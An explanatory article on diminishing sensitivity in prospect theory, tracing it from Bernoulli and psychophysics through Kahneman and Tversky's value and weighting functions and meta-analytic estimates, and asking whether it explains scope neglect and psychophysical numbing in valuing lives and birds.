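# Diminishing sensitivity in prospect theory and its relation to scope neglect

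## What is diminishing sensitivity, and where does the idea come from?

Diminishing sensitivity is the principle that a given change has less impact on people the further it lies from the point they compare it with. For example, the difference between winning 100 and winning 200 feels larger than the difference between winning 1,100 and winning 1,200. The principle is part of prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky proposed the theory in *Prospect Theory* (1979) to replace the standard economic model. They worked mainly with money, but they expected the theory to extend to other things, including the number of lives a policy might save. Later researchers used the theory to explain scope neglect, the tendency to value a good or a harm with little regard to its size.

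### The reference point

Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 on top of whatever they owned. These people then chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000 or nothing. This was Problem 11 in the paper, and 84% took the certain 500. In Problem 12 a different group of 68 people imagined receiving 2,000, and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Here 69% took the gamble. (The sums were in Israeli pounds; the median family took home about 3,000 a month.)

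The two problems are the same once the gift is counted. In both, the certain option leaves a person 1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves them either 1,000 or 2,000 richer, with equal chances. Anyone who cared only about final wealth would make the same choice in both. Most respondents apparently ignored the gift, because both options in each problem included it, and judged the remaining amounts as gains or losses.

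People count gains and losses from a reference point, which is usually the status quo, but expectations can move it. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's examples, an employee who finds an unexpected tax deduction in a pay cheque experiences it as a loss, not a smaller gain. In another, a business owner who gets through a slump better than competitors may treat a small loss as a gain.

The older view, which Problems 11 and 12 contradict, goes back to 1738, when the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, asked what a gamble is worth to a particular person. He imagined a very poor man holding a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 on average, yet Bernoulli thought the man would be sensible to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. His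 explanation was that a small gain brings utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. Adding up many small gains then gives a logarithmic curve:

utility = b × log(x / a)

where a is the person's starting wealth, x is their wealth afterwards and b is a constant. The curve is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly. One consequence is that even a fair bet is a bad one. A player with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on an even chance will end up with either 50 or 150, and on Bernoulli's curve that prospect is worth the square root of 50 × 150, or about 87 ducats. The player has given up 13 ducats' worth just by sitting down. A player with 200 ducats who makes the same bet gives up only about six.

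This resembles diminishing sensitivity for gains, where the two ideas produce similar curves, but for losses the curves bend in opposite directions. Each further ducat lost hurts more than the one before on Bernoulli's curve, because the loser is getting poorer, but less on Kahneman and Tversky's, because the loser is getting further from the reference point.

No curve over total wealth can explain the answers to Problems 11 and 12. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, called the assumption that people value final states "Bernoulli's error" and described thought experiments that had persuaded him and Tversky to drop it. Few people would accept an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, and being $100 poorer would not change their minds. If they must instead choose between losing $100 for certain and an even chance of winning $50 or losing $200, the gamble looks much better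 than the certain loss, and being $100 richer would not change that. But with the extra $100, the second choice leads to the same final sums as the first does without it.

Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wealth matters. They compared a person's attitude to money to a book in which each page shows the curve for one level of wealth, and they thought the curves probably get straighter as people get richer. But they doubted that moderate differences in wealth change many choices. They estimated that most people, across a wide range of wealth, value a 50% chance of winning 1,000 at between 300 and 400.

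### From sensation to money

The shape of the curve came from research on perception. Kahneman and Tversky observed that people find it easier to tell a 3-degree change in room temperature from a 6-degree change than to tell a 13-degree change from a 16-degree one. They proposed that, similarly, the difference between monetary gains of 100 and 200 seems greater than the difference between gains of 1,100 and 1,200, and that the same usually goes for losses.

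Their temperature example belongs to psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. The German physiologist Ernst Weber found in the 1830s that the smallest change a person can notice, ΔS, is a fixed fraction, k, of the size of the stimulus, S: ΔS = kS. His former student Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that the strength of a sensation, ψ, grows with the logarithm of the stimulus: ψ = m ln(S/S₀), where S₀ is the weakest stimulus a person can detect and m is a constant. In the twentieth century the American psychologist S. S. Stevens replaced the logarithm with a power: ψ = M × S^b, where M is a constant and b is the exponent.

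Under Fechner's law, doubling a stimulus always adds the same amount of sensation. Under the power law, as Stevens put it, equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation ratios, so doubling the stimulus always multiplies the sensation by the same factor. With an exponent of 0.5, a light has to be four times as intense to look twice as bright.

This supports a claim about money less than it might seem to, because sensations do not all behave alike. Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents Stevens' Power Law* lists exponents of 0.33 for the brightness of a patch of light in the dark and 0.67 for loudness, but 1.0 for the length of a line and 1.45 for heaviness. People judge length in proportion to actual length, and their sense of weight grows faster than the weight itself. So even if money does behave like a sensation, someone still has to find out which one it resembles.

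Telling two amounts apart is different from caring about the difference. The temperature example concerns telling amounts apart, and nobody has trouble telling 1,100 from 1,200 on paper. Algom points out in *The Weber–Fechner Law* that Weber's law does not apply to written numbers, since any young child can tell 3 from 4 perfectly. (It does apply when people judge the number of things in a display by eye.) He also stresses that the laws are independent of each other, and that Weber's law describes what people can detect but includes no measure of how strong a sensation feels. A claim about the value of money therefore needs something closer to Fechner's law or Stevens's, which do include such a measure.

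Kahneman and Tversky called the extension to money a hypothesis. They cited some support from the psychologists Galanter and Pliner, who had measured how large people perceive gains and losses to be. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) cites a 1962 study by Galanter as evidence that the exponent for money is below 1.

Bernoulli derived his logarithmic curve for money more than a century before Fechner published one for sensation. According to Algom, Fechner knew of Bernoulli's derivation and thought his own was more general. Masin, Zudini and Antonelli (2009) go further, concluding in *Early Alternative Derivations of Fechner's Law* that Fechner built on Bernoulli's principles. Prospect theory added the idea of measuring from a reference point.

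### The value function

The 1979 paper described the curve in words and a sketch. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it a formula, and by then they were calling the principle diminishing sensitivity, a name the 1979 paper had not used. The formula is a version of Stevens's power law, with x as the gain or loss and v(x) as its subjective value:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

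v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The numbers are medians from an experiment with 25 graduate students. An exponent of 1 would make the curve for gains a straight line, so an exponent of 0.88 bends it only slightly. A gain of 100 has a value of about 58, and a gain of 200 has a value of about 106. Going from 100 to 200 therefore adds about 48, while going from 1,100 to 1,200 adds about 38. That is about a fifth less, even though the starting point is eleven times as far from zero.

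Even this slight curvature can decide a close choice. If we ignore any distortion of the probabilities, the certain 500 in Problem 11 has a value of about 237. An even chance of 1,000 is worth about 218, half the 437 that 1,000 would be worth for certain, so the certain 500 is preferred. The second 500 adds less value than the first, so half a chance of both is worth less than one for certain. For losses, the same arithmetic favours the gamble, because losing 500 for certain has a value of about −534 and an even chance of losing 1,000 has a value of about −491. The second 500 hurts less than the first, so people have a reason to risk losing it for a chance of losing nothing.

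However, Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that both patterns could arise even if the value function were straight, because in prospect theory people also multiply each value by a decision weight, which can differ from the stated probability. They tried to remove the effect of these weights by giving every prize in a problem the same probability, which makes the weights cancel out under the rules of the 1979 theory. People chose between a 25% chance of 6,000 and a gamble offering a 25% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 2,000. Of the 68 respondents, 82% preferred the gamble with two smaller prizes, which suggests that people value 6,000 less than 4,000 and 2,000 valued separately. When the sums were losses, 70% of another group preferred to risk the single large loss.

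Diminishing sensitivity is distinct from loss aversion, the finding that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. In the formula, the 2.25 represents loss aversion and the exponent of 0.88 represents diminishing sensitivity. If the exponent were 1 and the 2.25 stayed, the value function would be two straight lines meeting at the reference point, with the steeper line for losses. Loss aversion explains why most people refuse a 50-50 bet unless, as Kahneman reports, they stand to win at least twice what they could lose. It does not explain Problem 12, where both options are losses, because the 2.25 multiplies the value of both and so doesn't change which is better.

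Kahneman and Tversky also allowed for exceptions. Losing 1,200 instead of 1,100 should matter less than losing 200 instead of 100, they wrote, "unless the larger loss is intolerable". Someone who needs $60,000 to buy a house may value extra money especially highly near that sum. Another person may become far more averse to losses near the point where they would have to sell their house and move to a worse neighbourhood. Bernoulli had noticed the same kind of case, in which a rich prisoner who is 2,000 ducats short of buying his freedom may value that sum more than a poorer man does. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that such exceptions are more common among losses, because large losses often force people to change how they live. That may be why they called the value function "normally" concave for gains but only "often" convex (bending the other way) for losses. The exception is awkward for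 the theory because it applies to the largest losses, where diminishing sensitivity would otherwise predict the weakest response to each additional unit lost.

### Probability

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman extended the principle from outcomes to probabilities. Probabilities have two natural points of comparison, impossibility and certainty, rather than the single one that gains and losses have. A change in probability should therefore matter most near either end of the scale and least in the middle. In their example, raising the chance of winning a prize by 10 percentage points has more impact when the chance goes from 0 to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, than when it goes from 30% to 40%.

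In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky also gave an example that they credited to Zeckhauser. Suppose you have to play Russian roulette but can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people feel they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although both reduce the probability of death by the same amount, one sixth.

The 1992 formula turns a stated probability p into a weight:

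w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how strongly the curve bends, and at γ = 1 the weight would equal the probability. The median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a gamble with a single prize, w(p) is the decision weight. With several prizes, the formula applies to the chance of winning at least a given amount, and the decision weight for each prize is the difference between two of the resulting values. With γ at 0.61, raising the probability from 0 to 10% adds about 0.19 to the weight, raising it from 30% to 40% adds only 0.05, and raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.29.

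People give low probabilities more weight than they should, and this can outweigh the effect of the value function's curvature. In 1979, 72% of respondents preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 to a certain 5, although a concave value function on its own would favour the certain 5. With losses, 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, a choice similar to buying insurance.

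The formula is also least reliable for probabilities this small. Tversky and Kahneman found that it fitted their data reasonably well between 5% and 95%. They warned that behaviour becomes erratic outside the middle of the scale, and that people may give a very small probability far too much weight or ignore it altogether.

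## Do choices about money bear it out?

The most direct evidence for the curve in the 1979 paper came from the two problems in which every gain or loss had the same probability, Problem 13 for gains and Problem 13′ for losses. Most people preferred separate chances of winning 4,000 and 2,000 to a single chance of winning 6,000, but preferred a single chance of losing 6,000 to separate chances of losing 4,000 and 2,000. How much we can infer about the value function from these choices depends on how people weigh probabilities.

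### Splitting a prize

Kahneman and Tversky could cancel the decision weights in these problems because, in the 1979 theory, a prize's weight depends only on its own probability. Under that rule, the majority's choice in Problem 13 means that going from 4,000 to 6,000 adds less value than going from nothing to 2,000. If the value function were linear, the two gambles would be equally good.

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman replaced this rule for the weights, partly because it could make a plainly worse gamble look better. Two 25% chances of winning about the same sum could count for more than a 50% chance of winning a slightly larger sum. Under the new rule, the weights in Problem 13 no longer cancel. The split gamble offers a 50% chance of winning at least 2,000, including a 25% chance of winning 4,000, so the 4,000 gets a weight of w(0.25) and the 2,000 gets only the difference, w(0.50) − w(0.25).

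With the median γ of 0.61, w(0.25) is 0.2907 and w(0.50) is 0.4206, which leaves 0.1299 for the 2,000. With the median exponent of 0.88, the values of 6,000, 4,000 and 2,000 are about 2,112, 1,478 and 803. The two gambles then come out as follows:

single prize: 0.2907 × 2,112 ≈ 614

split prize: 0.2907 × 1,478 + 0.1299 × 803 ≈ 534

With its median parameter estimates, the 1992 theory predicts that most people will choose the single 6,000, but only 18% did. The prediction fails because the theory also applies diminishing sensitivity to probability, so the second 25% chance of winning something counts for less than half as much as the first. For the theory to predict the majority's choice, the first 2,000 would have to be worth 2.24 times as much as the step from 4,000 to 6,000. At an exponent of 0.88, it is worth only 1.27 times as much. The exponent would have to be below about 0.63.

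The theory also gets the losses wrong. With the median γ for losses, 0.69, the single loss scores 620 and the split loss 563, leaving out the loss-aversion factor of 2.25, which multiplies both. A higher score means a worse loss, so the theory predicts that people will prefer the split loss, but 70% chose the single one. To predict that choice, the exponent would have to be below about 0.71.

A straight value function still does even worse on both problems. If the 1992 weights are roughly right, the choices imply more diminishing sensitivity than the 1992 exponent provides. But the amount depends heavily on the weights, so two problems are not enough to determine it.

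People still choose much as they did in 1979. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the original 20 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, after updating the sums and converting them to local currencies. Across all countries combined, 16 of the 17 results replicated, meaning they were statistically significant and in the same direction as before. But when each country was analyzed separately, 77% of the effects were smaller than the originals. The replication is good evidence that the choices are real, but it cannot show how much of the pattern is due to the value function and how much to decision weights.

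### Measuring the curve

Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford with no special training in decision theory. Over three one-hour sessions, a computer showed each student a series of gambles, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50. The student chose between each gamble and each of seven certain amounts. A second, finer list then narrowed down the point at which the student switched between the gamble and the certain amount. The researchers took this point as the gamble's certainty equivalent, the certain sum that a person finds as attractive as the gamble. They collected certainty equivalents for 28 gambles over gains and 28 over losses, then fitted the formulas to each student's answers.

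The value function's curve accounts for less of these results than the decision weights do. The median certainty equivalent for an even chance of $100 or nothing was $36, below the average payout of $50. With the median decision weights and a straight value function, the formula would give $42. Curving the value function with an exponent of 0.88 lowers that to $37.

Two further questions depended less on small probabilities or the chance of winning nothing. In one, the students compared an even chance of $50 or $120 with an even chance of $20 or some larger prize. The median larger prize that made the two equally attractive was $149, so adding $29 to the larger prize made up for taking $30 off the smaller one. In the other question, which used larger sums, it took an extra $101 on the larger prize to make up for taking $75 off the smaller one. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the curvature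 for gains "is slight". They trusted the general pattern more than the estimates, because they had to assume a particular formula to get an exponent.

That assumption can distort the answer, because choosing the wrong formula for the decision weights also biases the estimate of the exponent. Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen (2009), in *A parametric analysis of prospect theory’s functionals for the general population*, reduced the problem with the trade-off method. Respondents name a prize that makes two gambles equally attractive, and their answer becomes one of the prizes in the next question. The probabilities stay the same, so the decision weights cancel, and each answer exceeds the last by the same amount of value. If sensitivity diminishes, the difference in money between successive answers grows.

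Booij and colleagues estimated a nearly straight value function from the answers of 1,935 members of the general public. It bent slightly in the direction that prospect theory predicts, for both gains and losses. They also listed earlier estimates, in which the exponent for gains ranged from 0.22 to 1.01. At 0.22, the step from 1,100 to 1,200 would be worth about a fifth as much as the step from 100 to 200. At 1.01, it would be worth slightly more than the step from 100 to 200.

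### What 812 estimates show

*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025), the largest summary of this research, combines 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. It reports curvature as 1 minus the exponent, so 0 means a straight line. The average curvature is 0.33 for gains and 0.29 for losses, or exponents of about 0.67 and 0.71.

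These averages imply a much more strongly curved value function than the 1992 numbers do:

| Exponent | Source | Value of going from 1,100 to 1,200, compared with going from 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | straight line | 100% |
| 0.88 | Tversky and Kahneman, gains and losses | 78% |
| 0.71 | Imai and colleagues, losses | 55% |
| 0.67 | Imai and colleagues, gains | 51% |

The averages also fit Problems 13 and 13′ better. With the average exponents and average decision weights, the 1992 theory narrowly predicts the majority's choice in both problems. In Problem 13, the split gamble scores 111 and the single prize 108. Such a small margin makes it hard to explain why 82% of people chose the split gamble.

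Imai and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured papers with particular amounts of curvature. They estimated a 95% chance that a new study of gains would find a concave curve. The curve also doesn't seem to depend on the use of imaginary money, a concern Kahneman and Tversky had in 1979. Studies with hypothetical payments found slightly straighter curves than studies with real ones, with exponents about 0.05 higher. Exponents were about 0.11 higher for outcomes other than money, such as health and time, but these studies often involved higher stakes too, so the type of outcome may not be the reason.

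In studies that measured both, the curvatures for gains and losses had a correlation of 0.76. This could be because a single principle shapes both sides of the curve, or because each study's method affected both measurements in the same way.

The method seems to matter a lot. Studies that used lists of certain amounts to find certainty equivalents reported exponents about 0.25 higher than studies that asked people to choose between two options. The 1992 experiment used such lists, while the 1979 problems were choices between two options. This difference in method may explain much of the gap between the 1992 exponent and the lower one that Problem 13 requires. Imai and colleagues warn that the studies also differed in other ways, so they cannot be sure that the method caused the higher exponents.

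If the method of measurement affected the curvature, prospect theory has a problem, because it assumes that people have the same value function however researchers measure it. Even after Imai and colleagues controlled for the method, the country, the type of payment and many other features of each study, about half of the variation in curvature remained unexplained. The average of 0.67 is therefore a poor guide to what any particular group of people will do.

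### Weaker evidence for losses

The evidence for diminishing sensitivity is weaker for losses than for gains. In the meta-analysis, about 24% of the estimates for losses and about 14% of those for gains show increasing sensitivity instead, meaning that each further unit lost or gained matters more than the one before.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tested how well the published estimates predict choices in a 2003 Zurich experiment, in which 179 people gave certainty equivalents for 25 gambles over gains and 25 over losses. Einsiedler drew exponents and decision weights at random from a range based on the literature and scored the resulting predictions. A score of 1 meant the best possible prediction, and 0 meant no better than guessing the midpoint between a gamble's two outcomes. The predictions scored 0.64 for gains but −0.29 for losses, worse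 than guessing the midpoint.

The main reason was that the exponent for losses came out at 1.40. With that exponent, going from a loss of 1,100 to 1,200 would hurt more than twice as much as going from a loss of 100 to 200. Einsiedler traced most of this to the two largest gambles, where people were more cautious than a power function allows. This caution resembles the exception Kahneman and Tversky made for intolerable losses, but it appeared at stakes small enough to offer in a laboratory.

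The result depends on how researchers fit the theory. Prospect theory still described the losses very well, with a score of 0.98, when Einsiedler chose the exponent to suit them. Earlier researchers fitted all 50 gambles together and got an exponent for losses of 0.975, which gives an almost straight line. Neither figure shows much diminishing sensitivity to losses in this experiment.

### Is the curve a matter of perception?

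The economists Khaw, Li and Woodford proposed a different explanation in 2021. They suggested that people may value each unit of money equally and want as much as possible on average, but have only a rough sense of how large a sum is. On this account, people can read "1,200" correctly but compare imprecise impressions of size when they choose.

The model works in two steps. First, a person forms an impression of the logarithm of a sum, with some random error. Second, because the impression is unreliable, the person adjusts it towards the sums they would normally expect to see. Large sums therefore tend to seem smaller than they are, and small sums larger. The person's typical estimate of a sum x is proportional to

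x^β, where β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Here σ² measures the spread of the sums the person expects, and ν² measures the error in their impressions, both on a logarithmic scale. With no error, β equals 1 and people respond to sums in proportion to their size. If σ² is twice ν², β is two thirds, close to the average exponent for gains in the meta-analysis.

A person like this would usually take a certain 500 over an even chance of 1,000, despite valuing every unit of money equally. They would choose the gamble half the time only if the prize were about 1,400, or 2.8 times the certain amount. The same compression makes a gamble look better than a certain loss, so the model reproduces the curve on both sides of the reference point.

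Unlike a fixed value function, this account also predicts that the curve should become straighter when people perceive sums more precisely and more bent when they are less sure. That could explain why estimates vary so much between methods, and Imai and colleagues consider accounts of this kind a leading candidate for explaining their results. But much of the experimental support they cite concerns probabilities, not sums. In one experiment, the economist Ryan Oprea removed the risk from a set of choices but kept them equally complicated, and people still responded too weakly to the numbers that had stood for probabilities. This suggests that part of what looks like an attitude to risk is difficulty with the calculation, but it does not show that the same is true of the value function.

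The two explanations differ on whether someone who takes the certain 500 is making a mistake. If the curve reflects preferences, they are getting what they want, but if it reflects imprecise perception, they have underestimated the larger prize and might choose differently with a better sense of its size.

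## Is scope neglect the same effect?

Researchers use the term scope neglect for two results that need separate explanations. In some experiments, people value an action only slightly more when it saves more lives. In others, they value an action less when more people are in danger, even though it saves the same number of lives. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues named this second result psychophysical numbing. The value function can produce both results, but this depends on whether people count the lives as gains or losses.

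### Lives as gains, deaths as losses

Suppose people count each life saved as a gain, starting from zero. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, write the response to N victims as

R = X × N^b

where X is the response to one victim and b is the exponent. If b is 1, every life counts equally. If b is 0.67, the average for monetary gains, saving 10,000 people is worth 22 times as much as saving 100. The psychologist Paul Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, gives the example of saving 88 lives instead of 87, which hardly feels different.

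The number of people in danger does not appear in this formula. Saving 4,500 refugees is a gain of 4,500 whether the camp holds 11,000 people or 250,000, so there should be no numbing. To get numbing from the curve, people have to take a state in which nobody dies as their reference point and count deaths as losses. Saving s of the N people in danger is then worth

N^b − (N − s)^b

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues compare cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 with cutting one from 99,000 to 98,000. If the value function has an exponent of 0.71, the average for monetary losses, the first reduction is worth about 3.4 times as much as the second.

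Slovic plots the curve against lives saved and cites the numbing experiments in support of it, but they support it only if people count deaths as losses. The first lives saved are worth the most if people count lives saved as gains, whereas the last are worth the most if people count deaths as losses, because saving them brings the toll closest to zero.

### The refugee camps

In their first experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine being an official in a small country and to compare possible programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 lives by bringing clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with a roads programme and a jobs programme at home, but not with the other water programme. On a scale from −6 to 6, they slightly preferred the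 small-camp programme to the domestic ones (0.45) and the domestic ones to the large-camp programme (−0.20). When the researchers asked directly about the two camps, 44% of the students thought it better to save the lives in the smaller camp, 42% saw no difference and 14% chose the larger camp.

The effect was larger in a second experiment, in which 162 students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and decided to send the plane in 93% of cases for small camps and 59% for large ones. These figures leave out the 17% of students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

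This experiment also helps separate curvature from attention to proportions, because the researchers varied how much clean water each camp already had. The plane always met 45% of the need in a small camp and 2% in a large one, which implies about 3,300 victims in a small camp and 75,000 in a large one. It came either early, when the camp had only 5% of the water it needed, or late, when it brought the camp up to 95%. In a large camp at the late stage, only about 5,250 victims still lacked water before the plane came, not many more than in a small camp at the early stage. Someone who cared about the number of deaths remaining should rate those two cases similarly.

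| Camp and stage | Victims without water, before and after | Relative value on the loss curve (exponent 0.71) | Approximate benefit rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, late | 1,670 → 170 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Small, early | 3,170 → 1,670 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Large, late | 5,250 → 3,750 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Large, early | 71,250 → 69,750 | 1.0 | 4.3 |

(The ratings in the table combine the averages for camp size and for stage, which did not interact significantly.)

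The students rated aid to the large camp at the late stage much more like aid to the other large camp, where the plane also helped 2% of victims, although the loss curve predicts a rating closer to those for the small camps. They valued late aid about half a point more than early aid, as the curve predicts, but camp size made a difference of almost two points. Stage did not significantly affect whether they sent the plane. Most of the numbing in this experiment therefore seems to come from attention to proportions, or perhaps to the size of the camp itself, rather than from the curve.

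Dickert and colleagues suggest that people rely on proportions because they are easier to judge. Saving 80% of the people at risk is clearly good, but saving 80 people is hard to judge without something to compare it with. In their small study, most participants said that aid should rise in step with the number of people in need. Yet two thirds chose to feed 102 of 115 starving people rather than 105 of 247. The loss curve favours the same choice, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

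### A fixed sum for a cure

In the third experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, 165 students imagined running a charity and stated how many lives a treatment would have to save in a year to deserve $10 million. The treatments were for three diseases, which killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students gave higher numbers for deadlier diseases, with median answers of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% gave the same number for all three, with a median of 100.

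Curvature could produce the first group's answers, but the curve would have to bend far more than the one for money. If saving 9,000 out of 15,000 people is just worth $10 million, a loss curve with an exponent of 0.71 implies that saving about 24,000 out of 290,000 is also just worth $10 million. Raising that number to 100,000 would take an exponent of about 0.24, which also gives about 62,000 for the middle disease, close to the median answer. Someone who cared only about the proportion saved would have asked for 174,000 out of 290,000.

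However, this curve does not predict how most of the students answered the next task. The same students then saw three treatments side by side, which would save 10,000 of the 15,000, 15,000 of the 160,000 and 20,000 of the 290,000. With an exponent of 0.24, or even 0.71, the treatment that saves 10,000 is worth the most. But 60% of the students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only 16% by the proportion saved. The other 24% ranked them in some other order.

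The researchers thought two changes might have helped. The students could compare the treatments directly, and the description emphasized the lives saved instead of the size of the disease. Neither change should matter so much if people have a stable curve for deaths.

### 2,000 birds or 200,000

The best-known study of how value grows with the number saved is *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992). The researchers told people at two shopping malls that ducks and geese were drowning in ponds of waste oil. They asked each person the most their household would pay per year, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with netting. One group read that this would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

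Each group had between 281 and 288 people, and the differences were not statistically significant. The answers varied widely, but even allowing for sampling error, the average for 200,000 birds is unlikely to be more than about 1.6 times the average for 2,000. Exxon paid for the research after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when it expected the government to use similar surveys to claim damages. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

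The questionnaire's wording may have made the numbers of deaths seem more alike. It described them as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the 8.5 million birds that migrate through the region, so anyone thinking in proportions would have seen a small problem in every version.

Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade explained the result by the image the question brings to mind. People picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and how they feel about that bird largely determines how much they offer. This is a different process from diminishing sensitivity. On the value function, an extra 198,000 birds would still add a great deal of value, but if people respond to a typical bird, the number of birds hardly affects their judgement.

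Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had earlier suggested that people pay for moral satisfaction and stop when they feel they have done their part. That would also make the answers nearly the same for any number of birds, so the bird study cannot show which explanation is correct.

Economists who defend contingent valuation, the use of surveys to price things that nobody sells, think critics have made too much of such results. Richard Carson and his co-authors argue in *Contingent Valuation* (2001) that careful design can solve many of the alleged problems, and that the literature as a whole does not show answers to be inconsistent with economic theory. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study with Desvousges and colleagues, wrote in 2010 that detecting a response to scope was still difficult. But he thought the standard test was unusually demanding, because each person sees only one level of the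 good, while shoppers can compare options. He cited a study in which people who could compare several levels of a good were more sensitive to scope.

The two sides are partly arguing about different standards. A survey passes the usual scope test if people offer detectably more for a larger benefit, even if the increase is far from proportional. In a survey by Carson and Robert Mitchell, making the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water about 600 times as high clearly raised the average offer, but only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

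People sometimes respond to a number other than the one that matters most for the decision. In *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid* (2013), Evangelidis and Van den Bergh found that donations after natural disasters depended on how many people had died, not on how many survivors were affected, even though the survivors are the ones the money can help.

### Comparing the curves

If diminishing sensitivity explains scope neglect, we might expect similar exponents for money, lives and birds. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe a study by Summers, Slovic and others in which people judged the size of death tolls from wars. The exponent was 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths would seem only about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues say three times, but that would require an exponent of 0.5.)

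Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 UK residents to imagine being a government minister who could give up to £100,000 to each of 12 projects to save people from flooding. On average, they gave about £13,000 to save one person in the UK and about £76,000 to save 10,812 people, which implies an exponent of about 0.19.

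| What people judged | Exponent | Effect of a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| War deaths, stated per day | 0.99 | × 95 |
| Money, 1992 estimate | 0.88 | × 58 |
| Money gains, average of many studies | 0.67 | × 22 |
| War deaths, stated per war | 0.32 | × 4.4 |
| Risk from drinking water | 0.22 | × 2.7 |
| Saving people in the UK from floods | 0.19 | × 2.4 |
| Saving birds | 0.02 | × 1.1 |

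These numbers are not strictly comparable, because the war study measured how large a death toll seems and the others measured what people would choose or pay. The spending limit also probably makes the exponent for floods too low. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler point out that spending per person already fell steeply between one life and 32, where only two or three people gave the maximum. But the limit can matter even when few people reach it. Someone who wanted to spend the same amount on every life could give at most £9.25 to save one person, because anything more would put them over the £100,000 limit for the largest group.

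Still, the gap between money and birds is too large for differences in method alone to explain convincingly. If the curve for money applied to birds, 200,000 birds would be worth at least 22 times as much as 2,000. Diminishing sensitivity may contribute, but something else must account for most of the flatness in how people value the birds.

The war study is a problem for any fixed curve for deaths. When the researchers stated the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.99, and people's judgements became almost proportional to the number of deaths. If the wars lasted equally long, a fixed power curve would give 0.32 both times, because dividing every toll by the same number leaves the exponent unchanged. This holds even though the smaller daily tolls fall on a steeper part of the curve.

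The psychologists Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed in 2009 that people judge a death toll by its rank among the tolls they remember, rather than on a fixed curve (Olivola explains the idea in the British Academy Review, 2010). Suppose someone remembers ten disasters: six killed fewer than 10 people, two killed between 10 and 100, one killed between 100 and 1,000, and one killed more. A toll of 10 ranks above six of them, 100 above eight, and 1,000 above nine. Going from 10 deaths to 100 therefore has twice the impact of going from 100 to 1,000, although it adds a tenth as many deaths.

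On this account, sensitivity diminishes because small disasters are much more common than large ones, so it should diminish less in places where people hear about large disasters more often. Olivola and Sagara surveyed people in four countries and found that sensitivity diminished more sharply in Japan and the United States than in India and Indonesia, where large disasters are more frequent. These countries differ in many other ways, but the researchers also altered people's choices about deaths by changing which death tolls they saw beforehand, which is better evidence that experience affects the curve. This resembles Khaw, Li and Woodford's account of money, in which the sums people expect to see affect how large a new sum seems.

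### When more victims mean less concern

Some studies have found that total concern falls as the number of victims grows, which researchers call compassion collapse. Slovic describes it as something "that prospect theory missed". In an Israeli study, Kogut and Ritov showed people a photograph of either eight children who needed $300,000 in total for cancer treatment or one of those children, who needed the same amount alone. People donated much more to the single child. Slovic, Västfjäll and others found that the decline can begin with a second victim.

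No value function with a positive exponent can produce this result, because more lives are always worth at least slightly more, however flat the curve becomes. Dickert and colleagues instead model the collapse with a negative exponent, R = X × N^(−b). If b were 0.5, four victims would receive half the response that one does. They suggest several causes, none of which is a form of diminishing sensitivity. These include the difficulty of picturing many people at once, the urge to suppress overwhelming feelings and the discouraging thought of all the people one cannot help.

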